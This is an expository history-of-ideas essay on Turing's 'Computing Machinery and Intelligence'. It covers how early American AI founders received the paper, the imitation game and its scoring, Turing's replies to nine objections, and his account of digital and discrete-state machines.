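# Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" and Its Reception by Early American AI Researchers

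## Turing, the first computers and the American founders of AI

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. Turing argued that people would one day program a digital computer to think, or at least to answer typed questions so well that an ordinary questioner would take it for a human being. He called this question-and-answer game the imitation game, and later writers renamed it the Turing test. He had made parts of the case in a 1948 report and returned to it in radio broadcasts in 1951 and 1952, but according to the biographical website *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, he expressed the view most fully and confidently in the 1950 paper.

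Artificial intelligence began as a field of research in the United States a few years later, and most histories date its start to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire. John McCarthy, the young mathematician who organised the workshop and named the field, later credited Turing with being the first to understand that programming computers was the main way to achieve artificial intelligence. Yet McCarthy and the other American founders seem to have reached that view largely without Turing's paper, and perhaps without having read it. Did they really miss the paper, and if so, how?

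### Turing in 1950

Turing was 38 when the paper came out and worked at the University of Manchester. Mathematicians knew him for his 1936 paper, "On Computable Numbers". He had wanted to settle whether a mechanical method could decide whether any given statement of formal logic is provable, so he needed to define a mechanical method exactly. He imagined a machine, now called a Turing machine, that moves along a paper tape one square at a time, reads the symbol there, and follows a finite table of rules to write, erase or move on. He proved that no such machine could settle every case. He also showed that a single "universal" machine can do the work of all the others if their rules are first written on its tape in code. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* notes that engineers of the time thought in terms of a different machine for each purpose.

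During the war Turing worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he learned of Colossus, a fast electronic machine for attacking German ciphers. A history by the University of Manchester credits him with seeing that Colossus's speed, combined with a stored program, would make his universal machine practical. By the end of 1945 he had designed such a machine, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), for the National Physical Laboratory near London. The project stalled and he left, and in September 1948 the mathematician Max Newman recruited him to Manchester, where he worked on programming for the university's new computer.

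His claims about thinking machines soon started arguments there. In October 1949 the philosopher Dorothy Emmet convened a seminar, "Mind and the Computing Machine", to discuss them. It made little progress, and *Manchester minds and MIT ones* speculates that one participant's obtuseness provoked Turing into writing the *Mind* paper.

### The stored-program computer

A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same memory as its data, so its operators can load a new program the way they load new numbers, without changing the hardware. The computer also fetches each instruction at electronic speed. ENIAC, the large electronic calculator that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had working in 1945, did not store its programs this way. Its operators could set it to many tasks, but changing the program completely could take them days. A stored-program computer is a physical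 version of Turing's universal machine, except that its memory is limited.

Americans could learn of this design without Turing. The mathematician John von Neumann had described it in a 1945 draft report on ENIAC's successor, and a summer course in Philadelphia spread the idea in 1946. Computer designers still call a machine of this kind a "von Neumann computer".

Fewer than ten of these machines existed in October 1950, even counting an Australian machine, an early version of MIT's Whirlwind and the unreliable American BINAC. The first was a small experimental computer at Manchester known as the Baby, which ran in June 1948 with a memory of 32 words. Cambridge followed with EDSAC in May 1949. In 1950 the US National Bureau of Standards started up SEAC in Washington and SWAC in Los Angeles, and the National Physical Laboratory started up a cut-down version of Turing's ACE.

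Turing's own university had none that month. *Who was First?* says it had shut down its Mark 1 in August to wait for a commercial version from Ferranti. ETHW's *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951* dates the delivery to 12 February 1951. IBM did not deliver its first stored-program computer, the 701, until 1953, according to the University of Manchester. Even in 1956, the world had only a few hundred computers (Hertog 2026). An American student who wanted to build an intelligent machine in 1950 had probably never used a computer.

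### Cybernetics and automata theory

Such a student would have had cybernetics instead. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, defined it as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine, and took the name from the Greek for "steersman". Its central idea is feedback. A steersman sees the boat drift, moves the rudder, watches the result and corrects again. A thermostat works this way, and so does a body that keeps its temperature steady.

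Some cyberneticians built devices to show the principle. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat from four connected electrical units, each with a magnetic needle. If a needle swung away from the centre and hit its stop, the machine rearranged its own connections and tried again, until all the needles settled. But the homeostat kept no memory of old solutions, and the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units, according to notes of a talk Ashby gave on it, reproduced in Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*.

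Cybernetics also had a theory of the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had argued that nerve cells work as on-off switches, so a network of them amounts to a set of statements in formal logic. In *Conjoined Twins*, Haigh describes how von Neumann borrowed their vocabulary and wrote of a computer's "neurons", "organs" and "memory". Edmund Berkeley went further in *Giant Brains* (1949), the first popular book on computers. He considered computers thinking machines already, because they handled information and controlled the order of their own operations.

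Automata theory is more abstract. It is the mathematical study of idealised machines. The simplest kind, the finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them according to its input. A turnstile is an everyday example, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an endless tape to write on, so anyone who worked in this field knew Turing's name and his 1936 paper.

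### The American founders

Six Americans matter most here. In 1950 few of them were thinking about programs.

John McCarthy became interested in machine intelligence in September 1948, at a symposium on brain mechanisms at the California Institute of Technology, where he was starting graduate work in mathematics. He moved to Princeton in 1949 and completed a doctorate on differential equations in 1951. He also sketched a pair of finite automata, one representing a brain and the other its environment. Von Neumann urged him to write up the idea. According to Nilsson (2012), in *John McCarthy*, he did not because the "brain" would have contained no explicit representation of what a person knows. After posts at Princeton and Stanford, McCarthy moved to Dartmouth in February 1955, and that year he tried to program a computer for the first time.

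Marvin Minsky, a Harvard undergraduate in 1950, and his fellow student Dean Edmonds built a learning machine out of simulated nerve cells. Minsky wrote a Princeton thesis on neural nets in 1954, then returned to Harvard as a Junior Fellow. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was already famous for his theory of information. He had proposed a chess program in 1950 and liked to build gadgets from telephone relays, including a mechanical mouse that searched a maze. Nathaniel Rochester was an engineer at IBM in Poughkeepsie, New York, where he shared responsibility for designing the 701 and later managed information research.

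The remaining two, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, worked as a pair. Newell, a physics graduate, joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and programmed simulated air-defence exercises on the computers of the early 1950s, as Feigenbaum recounts in *Allen Newell*. Simon, a social scientist at the business school of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, met Newell while consulting at RAND, according to Popular Science. Haigh reports that Simon first encountered computers through Berkeley's *Giant Brains* and a mail-order kit for a "genuine brain machine". Newell turned to machine intelligence in 1954, after a talk by Oliver Selfridge, who had links to Wiener's circle. Newell began a chess program, and Simon and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw joined him.

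### The Dartmouth workshop

The workshop grew out of disappointment with a volume called *Automata Studies*. McCarthy and Minsky had spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories, and Shannon and McCarthy then invited papers for the volume. Too few of the papers dealt with making machines behave intelligently. McCarthy later explained that he wanted a name for the workshop that would "nail the flag to the mast". He chose "artificial intelligence", partly to keep clear of cybernetics and of Wiener.

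McCarthy spent the summer of 1955 with Rochester at IBM, and the two persuaded Minsky and Shannon to join them. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, the four proposed that ten people spend two months working on the conjecture that a machine can simulate any feature of intelligence that someone describes precisely enough. They sent it to the Rockefeller Foundation, which had earlier paid for some of Wiener's research. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked for $13,500, and Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. Morison called it "a modest gamble". IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND helped their own people to attend.

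The meeting ran for about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August 1956. Grace Solomonoff established this from the notes of her husband, Ray Solomonoff. He, McCarthy and Minsky were the only people who stayed throughout. About twenty others came and went, many for a day or less, and on most days between three and eight people sat in the mathematics classroom. McCulloch came, as did the British researcher Ashby. Donald MacKay, also British, was on the list but never arrived, and Turing had died two years earlier, in June 1954.

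Newell and Simon stayed only a few days, but McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, judged them the stars of the show. They presented the Logic Theorist, a program that searches for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. It did not yet run on a computer. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reprints Simon's account of its first run, on an evening in January 1956, when he handed index cards to his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each acted out one subroutine or one piece of memory. Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, date the first proof by a computer to August 1956, on RAND's JOHNNIAC.

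Arthur Samuel of IBM talked about his checkers program, which learned from play, and Alex Bernstein, also of IBM, talked about a chess program that was still unfinished. Minsky had a plan on paper for proving geometry theorems with the help of diagrams. On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about working on chess together. Minsky was strongly opposed and most of the others were unenthusiastic. The group produced no common project and no joint report. Ray Solomonoff privately thought the project "wasn't very suggestive", though he had met some interesting people. The name stayed in use, and McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon kept their ties and went on to found the three leading American centres for AI research.

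### Four kinds of acquaintance with a paper

Turing's name did come up that summer, when McCulloch told the group on 25 July that the human brain is a Turing machine. But Turing described that machine in his 1936 paper, which a mathematician could know thoroughly without reading *Mind*. McCarthy spent his summer at Bell Laboratories on a problem about Turing machines, and three years later, judging by McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, he had not thought much about using computers for AI.

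The question of whether the founders knew the 1950 paper is therefore too vague, because a founder might have heard of it, read it, cited it or taken ideas from it, and each leaves different evidence.

People can hear of a paper in conversation, and often the only evidence is someone's memory. McCarthy's memory was good but not perfect. He misremembered the amount he had requested from the Rockefeller Foundation as $15,000. He also had a vague feeling that he had come across the phrase "artificial intelligence" before 1955, but he never managed to trace the source.

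The best evidence that someone read Turing's paper is notes from the time, a marked copy, or a passage that responds to a detail only a reader would know. A recollection decades later is weaker evidence. Citations are the easiest to check, but a citation proves only that an author knew of the paper by a certain date, not that the author had read it. A missing citation proves even less, especially in a document as short as a funding proposal.

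Influence is the hardest to establish. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, calls the founders' definition of the AI problem "Turing-inspired", and both Turing and the founders did judge a machine by how it behaves. But that likeness could also come from a shared background, or from a book like Berkeley's. Showing influence requires a route by which the idea travelled, and some reason to prefer that route to the others. McCarthy's tribute does not supply one, because Turing could have been first without McCarthy having learned anything from him. Hindsight may also mislead, since, as Haigh (2014) observes in a column on Turing's place in computer science, a discipline, unlike a house, does not construct its foundations first but rather later.

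Even proof that the American founders had read Turing's paper would not settle whether it influenced them. At Dartmouth, for example, Ray Solomonoff circulated a paper on a machine that learns by induction. Simon saw it and later remembered it as "very imaginative", but by Grace Solomonoff's account it had no influence on him. Minsky saw the same ideas and said they completely replaced his older approach.

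## The imitation game and Turing's answers to nine objections

The imitation game is the part of Turing's paper that people remember, but according to Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Turing gave it little more than three of the paper's 28 pages. He spent about six on digital computers and more than eighteen on objections and learning machines.

### From a question to a game

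Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" To answer it, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter. Turing thought this absurd, so he replaced the question with one about a game.

In the imitation game, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room and an interrogator (C) sits in another. C knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. A tries to mislead C, and B tries to help. They type their answers so that C can't identify them by voice. If C asks about hair, A can claim that his longest strands are about nine inches long. B can protest that she is the woman, but A can type the same thing. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether C would decide wrongly as often as before. He offered this question as a replacement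 for "Can machines think?"

Typed answers separate a player's intellectual abilities from physical ones and let the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Given a chess position, the player takes fifteen seconds to find checkmate in one move.

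Turing changed the players several times as the paper went on. Gonçalves picks out four pairings.

| Player A | Player B | What Turing used the pairing for |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | Introducing the game, with a rate of wrong answers for comparison |
| Machine | Woman | Replacing the question "Can machines think?" |
| Digital computer | Another machine | Showing that a computer can pass for a different machine |
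| Digital computer | Man | Restating the question once he had explained what computers can do |

Turing narrowed "machine" to "digital computer" and asked about imaginable computers rather than the ones then working. Since a digital computer is a version of his universal machine, one with enough memory can imitate any discrete-state machine, meaning any machine that moves in sudden steps between a limited number of distinct states. Turing could therefore consider a single computer and ask whether more storage, more speed and the right program would let it play A's part well.

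Some commentators think the machine has to pass for a woman. Jack Copeland, in an introduction to the paper (2004), thinks this unlikely, because B is a man in the last version of the game and because Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that the machine must pretend to be a man. Copeland still uses the game between the man and the woman to set the score the machine must match. For instance, if interrogators go wrong in 40 per cent of games with a man as A, a machine succeeds if they go wrong as often when it plays A. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts this scoring for a real experiment. The scoring fits Turing's phrase "as often" well, but he did not return to the comparison and gave his forecast as a plain percentage.

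### The fifty-year forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The computers would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes), or about six thousand times the capacity he gave for the Manchester machine.

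Turing's prediction is more modest than it can seem. The machine has to fool the interrogator for only five minutes, and in only three games out of ten. An interrogator who guesses at random will be right half the time, so one who is right 70 per cent of the time still does better than chance.

The interrogator is also an average person, and in 1952 Turing added that interrogators should not be experts on machines. Gonçalves suggests that Turing expected experts to be biased against the machine. In his 1948 report, Turing had noted that one person might consider an object intelligent while another who had learned the rules of its behaviour would not.

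Turing gave 30 per cent as a prediction of how well computers would play by about the year 2000, not as a pass mark. He did not say that a computer playing at that level thinks, or how many games or interrogators a fair trial would need.

Turing then made a second prediction, that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This reads more naturally as a separate forecast about how people would talk than as a restatement of the first prediction in everyday language, which is how Gonçalves takes it. Turing had just dismissed the original question as "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he introduced the new prediction with "Nevertheless". The second prediction could also come true without anyone playing the game.

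Turing sounded less hopeful on the radio in 1952. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, reports that he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Proudfoot concludes that Turing never predicted a pass around the year 2000. That is right if passing means more than fooling three people in ten for five minutes. Still, the 1950 and 1952 estimates are hard to reconcile, since the 1950 game also allowed almost any question. Turing may have had a longer and harder interrogation in mind, or he may have grown more cautious. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception of the *Mind* article had made him careful.

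### The disputes behind the paper

Turing knew several of the people he was answering. In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves traces the paper to Turing's arguments with three of them: Douglas Hartree, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi.

In November 1946 Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and computing pioneer, wrote to *The Times* to object to the phrase "electronic brain", arguing that a computer could do only what its operators told it to. The same day, *The Daily Telegraph* reported Turing's view that, possibly in thirty years, it would be as easy to ask a machine a question as to ask a man. Hartree told the *Telegraph* that the fashion for decrying human reason led straight to Nazism.

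Turing replied in a lecture the following February. He agreed that people had so far used computers as slaves, on jobs they had thought out in full, but asked whether this always had to be so. A machine that could alter its own instructions might learn from experience. In June 1949 Hartree published a book that quoted Ada Lovelace's 1840s description of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She had written that it had no pretensions to originate anything.

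Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, joined the debate the same month with a public lecture in London, *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949). He would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing told *The Times* that he did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets, though another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The *British Medical Journal* supposed that he did not want people to take the remark too seriously.

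Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy and social studies, led the first session of Emmet's seminar on 27 October 1949. He argued from mathematical logic that minds can solve problems that machines cannot. According to the minutes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing described a machine that runs into a contradiction and retraces the steps that led to it. When Jefferson asked whether human beings did this kind of thing, Turing answered that mathematicians did.

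The group met again in December. Jules Bogue, an industrialist who attended, described the "amusing evening discussion" in a Christmas card to Warren McCulloch in Chicago. So at least one of the Americans who later came to Dartmouth had heard about these arguments ten months before the paper appeared. The card is not evidence that McCulloch later read the paper.

Gonçalves thinks the disputes explain why Turing moved from chess to conversation. For years chess had been his favourite example of a task for an intelligent machine. His 1948 report included a chess version of the imitation game, which *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) treats as an important source for the later versions. The chess version used two rather poor players and a "paper machine", a set of written instructions for playing chess that an operator follows by hand. One player had to tell whether the opponent was the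 other player or the machine. Turing wrote that he had tried something like it.

There is good evidence that Jefferson influenced the change. Turing's copy of Jefferson's lecture has heavy pencil marks on two passages. One is the demand for a sonnet, and the other discusses René Descartes, who had held that a parrot can repeat words but cannot use them to express its own thoughts.

The evidence for Polanyi's part is weaker. He dismissed chess because people can specify its rules, but he did so in a 1958 book, and the October minutes contain nothing about chess. Besides, Turing had already written in 1948 that learning languages would be the most impressive task for a machine, though he had set it aside as impractical.

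### The nine objections

Turing first considered the theological objection that thinking requires an immortal soul, which God gives to people but not to animals or machines. He replied that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit. He added that building thinking machines would be no more irreverent than having children, because in both cases people only provide a home for a soul that God creates. This reply works against the belief that God *could not* give a machine a soul, but someone who believes only that God *does not* could accept it.

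Turing gave even less space to what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He thought its supporters needed consolation more than refutation. This response is logically fair, because a frightening conclusion can still be true, but he did not discuss whether the fear was reasonable.

The mathematical objection was harder for Turing to dismiss, since he had proved one of the theorems behind it. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove within the system. Turing's 1936 result applies directly to machines. Suppose machine M answers yes-or-no questions about other machines, and someone asks it whether machine N will ever answer "Yes" to anything. A designer can make N work out M's answer to this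 question and then do the opposite. If M answers "Yes", N answers "No" to everything. If M answers "No", N answers "Yes". M is wrong either way, and can avoid error only by never answering. A person can see that M must fail here, and proponents of the objection conclude that the person's mind has a power that M lacks.

Turing answered that nobody had proved human minds to be free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they should not be too pleased to catch a machine in one. They also outdo only one machine at a time, and another might answer the question that M could not. Max Newman had argued at the seminar that Gödel's statements follow from a definite rule, so a machine could produce them as well.

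Turing's reply succeeds as a defence because the objector still has to show that people escape the limit the theorem sets on machines. But Turing did not show that people share the limit. He even allowed that for any given machine there might be a cleverer man, and for that man a cleverer machine, "and so on". Someone who believes that a good mathematician can always outdo the next machine therefore has no reason to concede.

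Turing quoted Jefferson's demand for a sonnet to present the argument from consciousness. He replied that, taken strictly, the argument means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, so the argument leads to solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. We ordinarily avoid this by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing guessed that, rather than accept solipsism, Jefferson would accept a test like the viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote.

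Turing imagined an oral examination about a sonnet. The examiner asks why the sonnet compares someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day, and the machine replies that "a spring day" would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, unlike Christmas.

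Turing's reply is strong against anyone who judges people by their conversation but asks for something more from a machine. It is weaker in offering only two choices, solipsism or his test. We have more evidence about other people than their conversation, because they have brains like ours and grew up as we did. A brain surgeon could say that without being a solipsist. Turing also admitted that there was something mysterious about consciousness, and claimed only that nobody had to solve the mystery before asking whether machines can think. His answer therefore supports a way of judging whether a machine thinks, but leaves open whether the machine feels anything.

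The arguments from various disabilities all have the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X", where Turing's examples of X include being kind, falling in love, making mistakes and enjoying strawberries and cream. He suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, did one job each and had almost no memory. He compared them to English children who conclude that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

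His best reply concerns mistakes. A machine that works perfectly can still reach a false conclusion, for instance by generalising from experience, as people do. If the interrogator sets sums to expose the machine by its accuracy, it can be programmed to make deliberate errors, which may explain the wrong total in the sample exchange. For most items on the list, though, he explained why people doubt that a machine could do them without showing that one could. He had little to say about love and kindness. He thought it would be idiotic to make a machine enjoy strawberries, but he conceded that a machine's inability to enjoy them might make friendship between people and machines more difficult.

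Lady Lovelace's objection came to Turing through Hartree. She had written that the Analytical Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing noted in a footnote that her sentence lacks the word "only", which later users of the argument tend to add. He agreed with Hartree that she was describing the evidence she had, and that her remark did not rule out a machine that learns. If any discrete-state machine could think for itself, the Analytical Engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed.

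Some critics put the point differently and say that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had calculated in a hurry and made mistakes. He blamed the objection on the false assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a person who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once.

Turing was right about that assumption, since a programmer may have no idea what a program will produce. But a user who is surprised after a careless calculation has learned something about themselves, and Turing expected critics to say so. He answered that appreciating a surprise takes a creative act, whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine. That is true, but it does not make the machine creative. His argument about the Analytical Engine also has a gap, because it assumes that some discrete-state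 machine can think for itself, which the critic denies. The real answer had to come from his proposal for learning machines, which he left for the end of the paper.

The next objection is that a discrete-state machine, which moves in steps, cannot copy the nervous system. The size of a nerve impulse can vary continuously, and a small error in it may make a large difference later. Turing replied that the machine does not have to copy the nervous system exactly. He supposed that an interrogator asks a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, for the value of π. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will type, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06 respectively. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

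This is one of his best replies, because it shows that imitation requires the computer to give the right *sort* of answer, not the exact answer a particular brain would have given at that moment. But the differential analyser is an easy example, because an engineer can measure how its errors are spread around the true value, while nobody had a similar measurement for a person in conversation. Turing seems to have seen the difficulty. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves quotes, he wrote that a big enough computer could calculate "random samples" of the behaviour of a network of neurons, but that this might take more storage than "we shall ever have".

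The argument from informality of behaviour goes back to the seminar, where Polanyi had insisted that a machine, unlike a mind, can be fully specified. Its premise is that no one can write a rule for every situation. A driver may have one rule for a red light and another for a green one, but no rule for when both come on together. The conclusion is that people are not machines, because they have no complete set of rules to live by.

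Turing agreed that people have no complete set of rules of conduct, but he denied that this proves they are not machines. Even if everything that lives by such a set is a machine, a thing without one might be a machine too. He also thought the argument confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. *Rules of conduct* are instructions that a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. *Laws of behaviour* are facts about how a body works, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. Nobody can know that people lack a complete set of laws of behaviour, because scientists can never say that they have searched enough.

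He backed this up with a program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to work out from these results what it would return for an untried number. He had similarly told Polanyi in October that it would be impossible to find the program inside even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

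Turing's example is enough to support his reply, because it shows that behaviour can follow strict laws that no observer can find. It does not show that human behaviour follows such laws, or that a digital computer could carry them out. Turing noted that a creature governed by laws of behaviour need not be a discrete-state machine. The example also raises a problem for anyone who hopes to program a mind by studying people, because it suggests that observation may never reveal the program.

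The last objection is the argument from extrasensory perception. Turing considered it quite a strong one and believed that the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming". He imagined an interrogator who holds up playing cards and asks for the suit. A telepathic man gets 130 right out of 400, while a computer that guesses at random gets 104, so the interrogator can identify the machine. Turing proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". This would protect the game but not answer the objection, because if people did think partly by telepathy, the room would exclude part of what he wanted to test. The objection has lost its force mainly because scientists no longer accept the evidence for telepathy.

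### What kind of test Turing meant

Writers have disagreed for decades about what the game was for. Copeland argues that Turing was not defining thinking as success in the game, although this is a common view, and he quotes three authors who hold it, including Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges. Turing called the game a "criterion" for thinking. He also raised the possibility that a machine might think in a way very different from a man's and lose the game for that reason, so thinking cannot simply mean winning. In Copeland's terms, success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. In the 1952 broadcast Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

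Copeland's case is convincing, and it matters for later objections to the test. A criterion only has to work for machines that people could really build, whereas a definition has to hold in every imaginable case, including that of a machine that merely looks up memorised replies.

Copeland and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and James Moor treat the game as a real experiment, one Turing expected people to carry out. The text gives them plenty of support. Turing considered how to hide the players' voices and prevent telepathy, and he mentioned compiling statistics from a number of interrogators. Near the end he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described".

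Gonçalves disagrees and calls the game a thought experiment. He compares it with a method described by the physicist Ernst Mach, in which one imagines a familiar case and changes it little by little. For example, a stone still falls when it is dropped from higher up, and we wouldn't expect this to stop being true at any particular height. A stone as far away as the moon would therefore tend to fall, and so must the moon itself. On this reading, Turing varied his players in the same way. If a man can pass for a woman, and a computer can pass for another machine, there is no obvious reason why a computer could not pass for a human being.

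Critics have long complained that Turing designed his experiment badly, among them the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford in 1995. Gonçalves answers that Turing changed the game as a concession to opponents who cared about language and dismissed chess. But the comparison with Mach also shows a weakness in Turing's argument, because the step from machine to human is much larger than the steps before it. A computer can imitate another discrete-state machine because someone can give it a complete table of that machine's states, but nobody has such a table for a human being.

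Gonçalves also goes further than the evidence in places. He suggests that Turing brought in a player of a particular sex because Jefferson had said that a real tortoise would find one of the physiologist Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises "a disappointing mate". But the passage about tortoises is not one of the two marked in Turing's copy, and Copeland's account of the scoring already explains why the game includes a man and a woman.

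Gonçalves also claims that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody built it specially to pass. Turing did say in a lecture of about 1951 that it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a structure planned beforehand. Yet he also described a program that would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator, and in 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". He objected to faking the learning but accepted deception during the game.

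The two sides may draw too sharp a line between a real experiment and a thought experiment. A reader in 1950 only had to imagine the game to follow Turing's argument, but someone would eventually have to play it to check his forecast.

Robin Gandy, a mathematician and Turing's student and close friend, wrote in a 1996 essay that Turing intended the paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to accept that computers could behave intelligently. He wrote the paper quickly and enjoyed it, and Gandy remembered him reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

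The paper supports this memory, which was published more than forty years later and is not strong evidence by itself. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he described two of his own comparisons, of the mind to an atomic pile and to an onion, as "recitations tending to produce belief". However, the fact that he was writing propaganda tells us little about whether his arguments were good.

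Turing did not persuade everyone in Manchester. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who had attended the October seminar, gave one of the first detailed replies in *Can Machines Think?* (1952). He quoted the Oxford dictionary, which contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. Turing had tried to rule out that kind of appeal to ordinary usage in the first paragraph of his own paper.

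## Why Turing thought programming a digital computer was the way

Turing's replies to the nine objections could at best show that nobody had proved thinking machines impossible. He gave his reasons for expecting such a machine, and for expecting it to be a programmed digital computer, elsewhere in the paper. He explained how computers work before the objections and proposed a way of teaching a machine after them.

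### The parts of a digital computer

At first Turing wanted to let engineers use any technique, including experimental methods that produced a working machine they could not explain. He also wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner". It was hard to do both because biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which he did not think would count as building a thinking machine. He therefore allowed only digital computers in the imitation game, since they had prompted the interest in thinking machines at the time. He conceded that this restriction looked drastic and tried to show that it was not.

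Turing began with a human computer, a person who does calculations by following a book of rules. This person may not depart from the rules and has as much paper as he needs. A digital computer does this work with three parts. The *store* holds the book of rules and whatever the person would write on the paper. The *executive unit* carries out single operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The *control* makes sure the machine follows the rules correctly and in the right order.

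Turing gave 6809430217 as an example of an instruction. The machine adds the number in position 6809 of the store to the one in position 4302, and puts the result back in position 4302. The final 17 stands for this kind of addition. The instruction has ten digits, the same as a number in the machine he was describing, so the store can hold both. Other instructions make the machine continue from a different place in the store, sometimes only if a certain position contains 0. This lets the machine repeat a few instructions until a condition is met. Turing compared this repetition to a mother who wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning until her shoes are ready. She can pin up one notice in the hall, telling him to call and to destroy the notice when he comes home with the shoes.

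Turing explained that to program a machine to do what a human computer does, one asks the person how he does it and translates the answer into instructions. This works for long division but is much less useful for conversation, because people cannot say how they converse. Turing's later proposal to teach the machine would get around this problem.

Turing also tried to rid his readers of a "superstition", the importance people attached to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. Babbage had designed the Analytical Engine to work with wheels and cards, yet it could have done the same calculations as the Manchester machine, about 100 times more slowly. Turing thought that anyone who wanted to find real similarities between brains and computers should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

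### A wheel, a lever and a lamp

A digital computer is one kind of discrete-state machine. Turing admitted that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything moves continuously. A light switch passes through positions between on and off, but for most purposes we can ignore those positions.

Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round 120 degrees once a second, so it has three positions, q₁, q₂ and q₃. Someone outside can stop the wheel with a lever, and a lamp lights when the wheel is at q₃. A small table describes the whole machine.

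| | Wheel at q₁ | Wheel at q₂ | Wheel at q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position if the lever is off | q₂ | q₃ | q₁ |
| Next position if the lever is on | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
| Lamp | Dark | Dark | Lit |

Suppose the wheel starts at q₁ with the lever off. After one second it is at q₂ and the lamp is dark. After two seconds it is at q₃ and the lamp lights. If someone then puts the lever on, the wheel stays at q₃ and the lamp stays lit. When they take it off, the wheel moves to q₁ and the lamp goes out. Anyone who has the table, the starting position and a record of the lever's positions can predict whether the lamp will be lit at any later time.

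Turing contrasted this with predicting the whole universe, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had thought possible in principle. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors do not grow like this in a discrete-state machine. A wheel that stops slightly out of place still counts as being at q₂, and its next click takes it to q₃ as usual.

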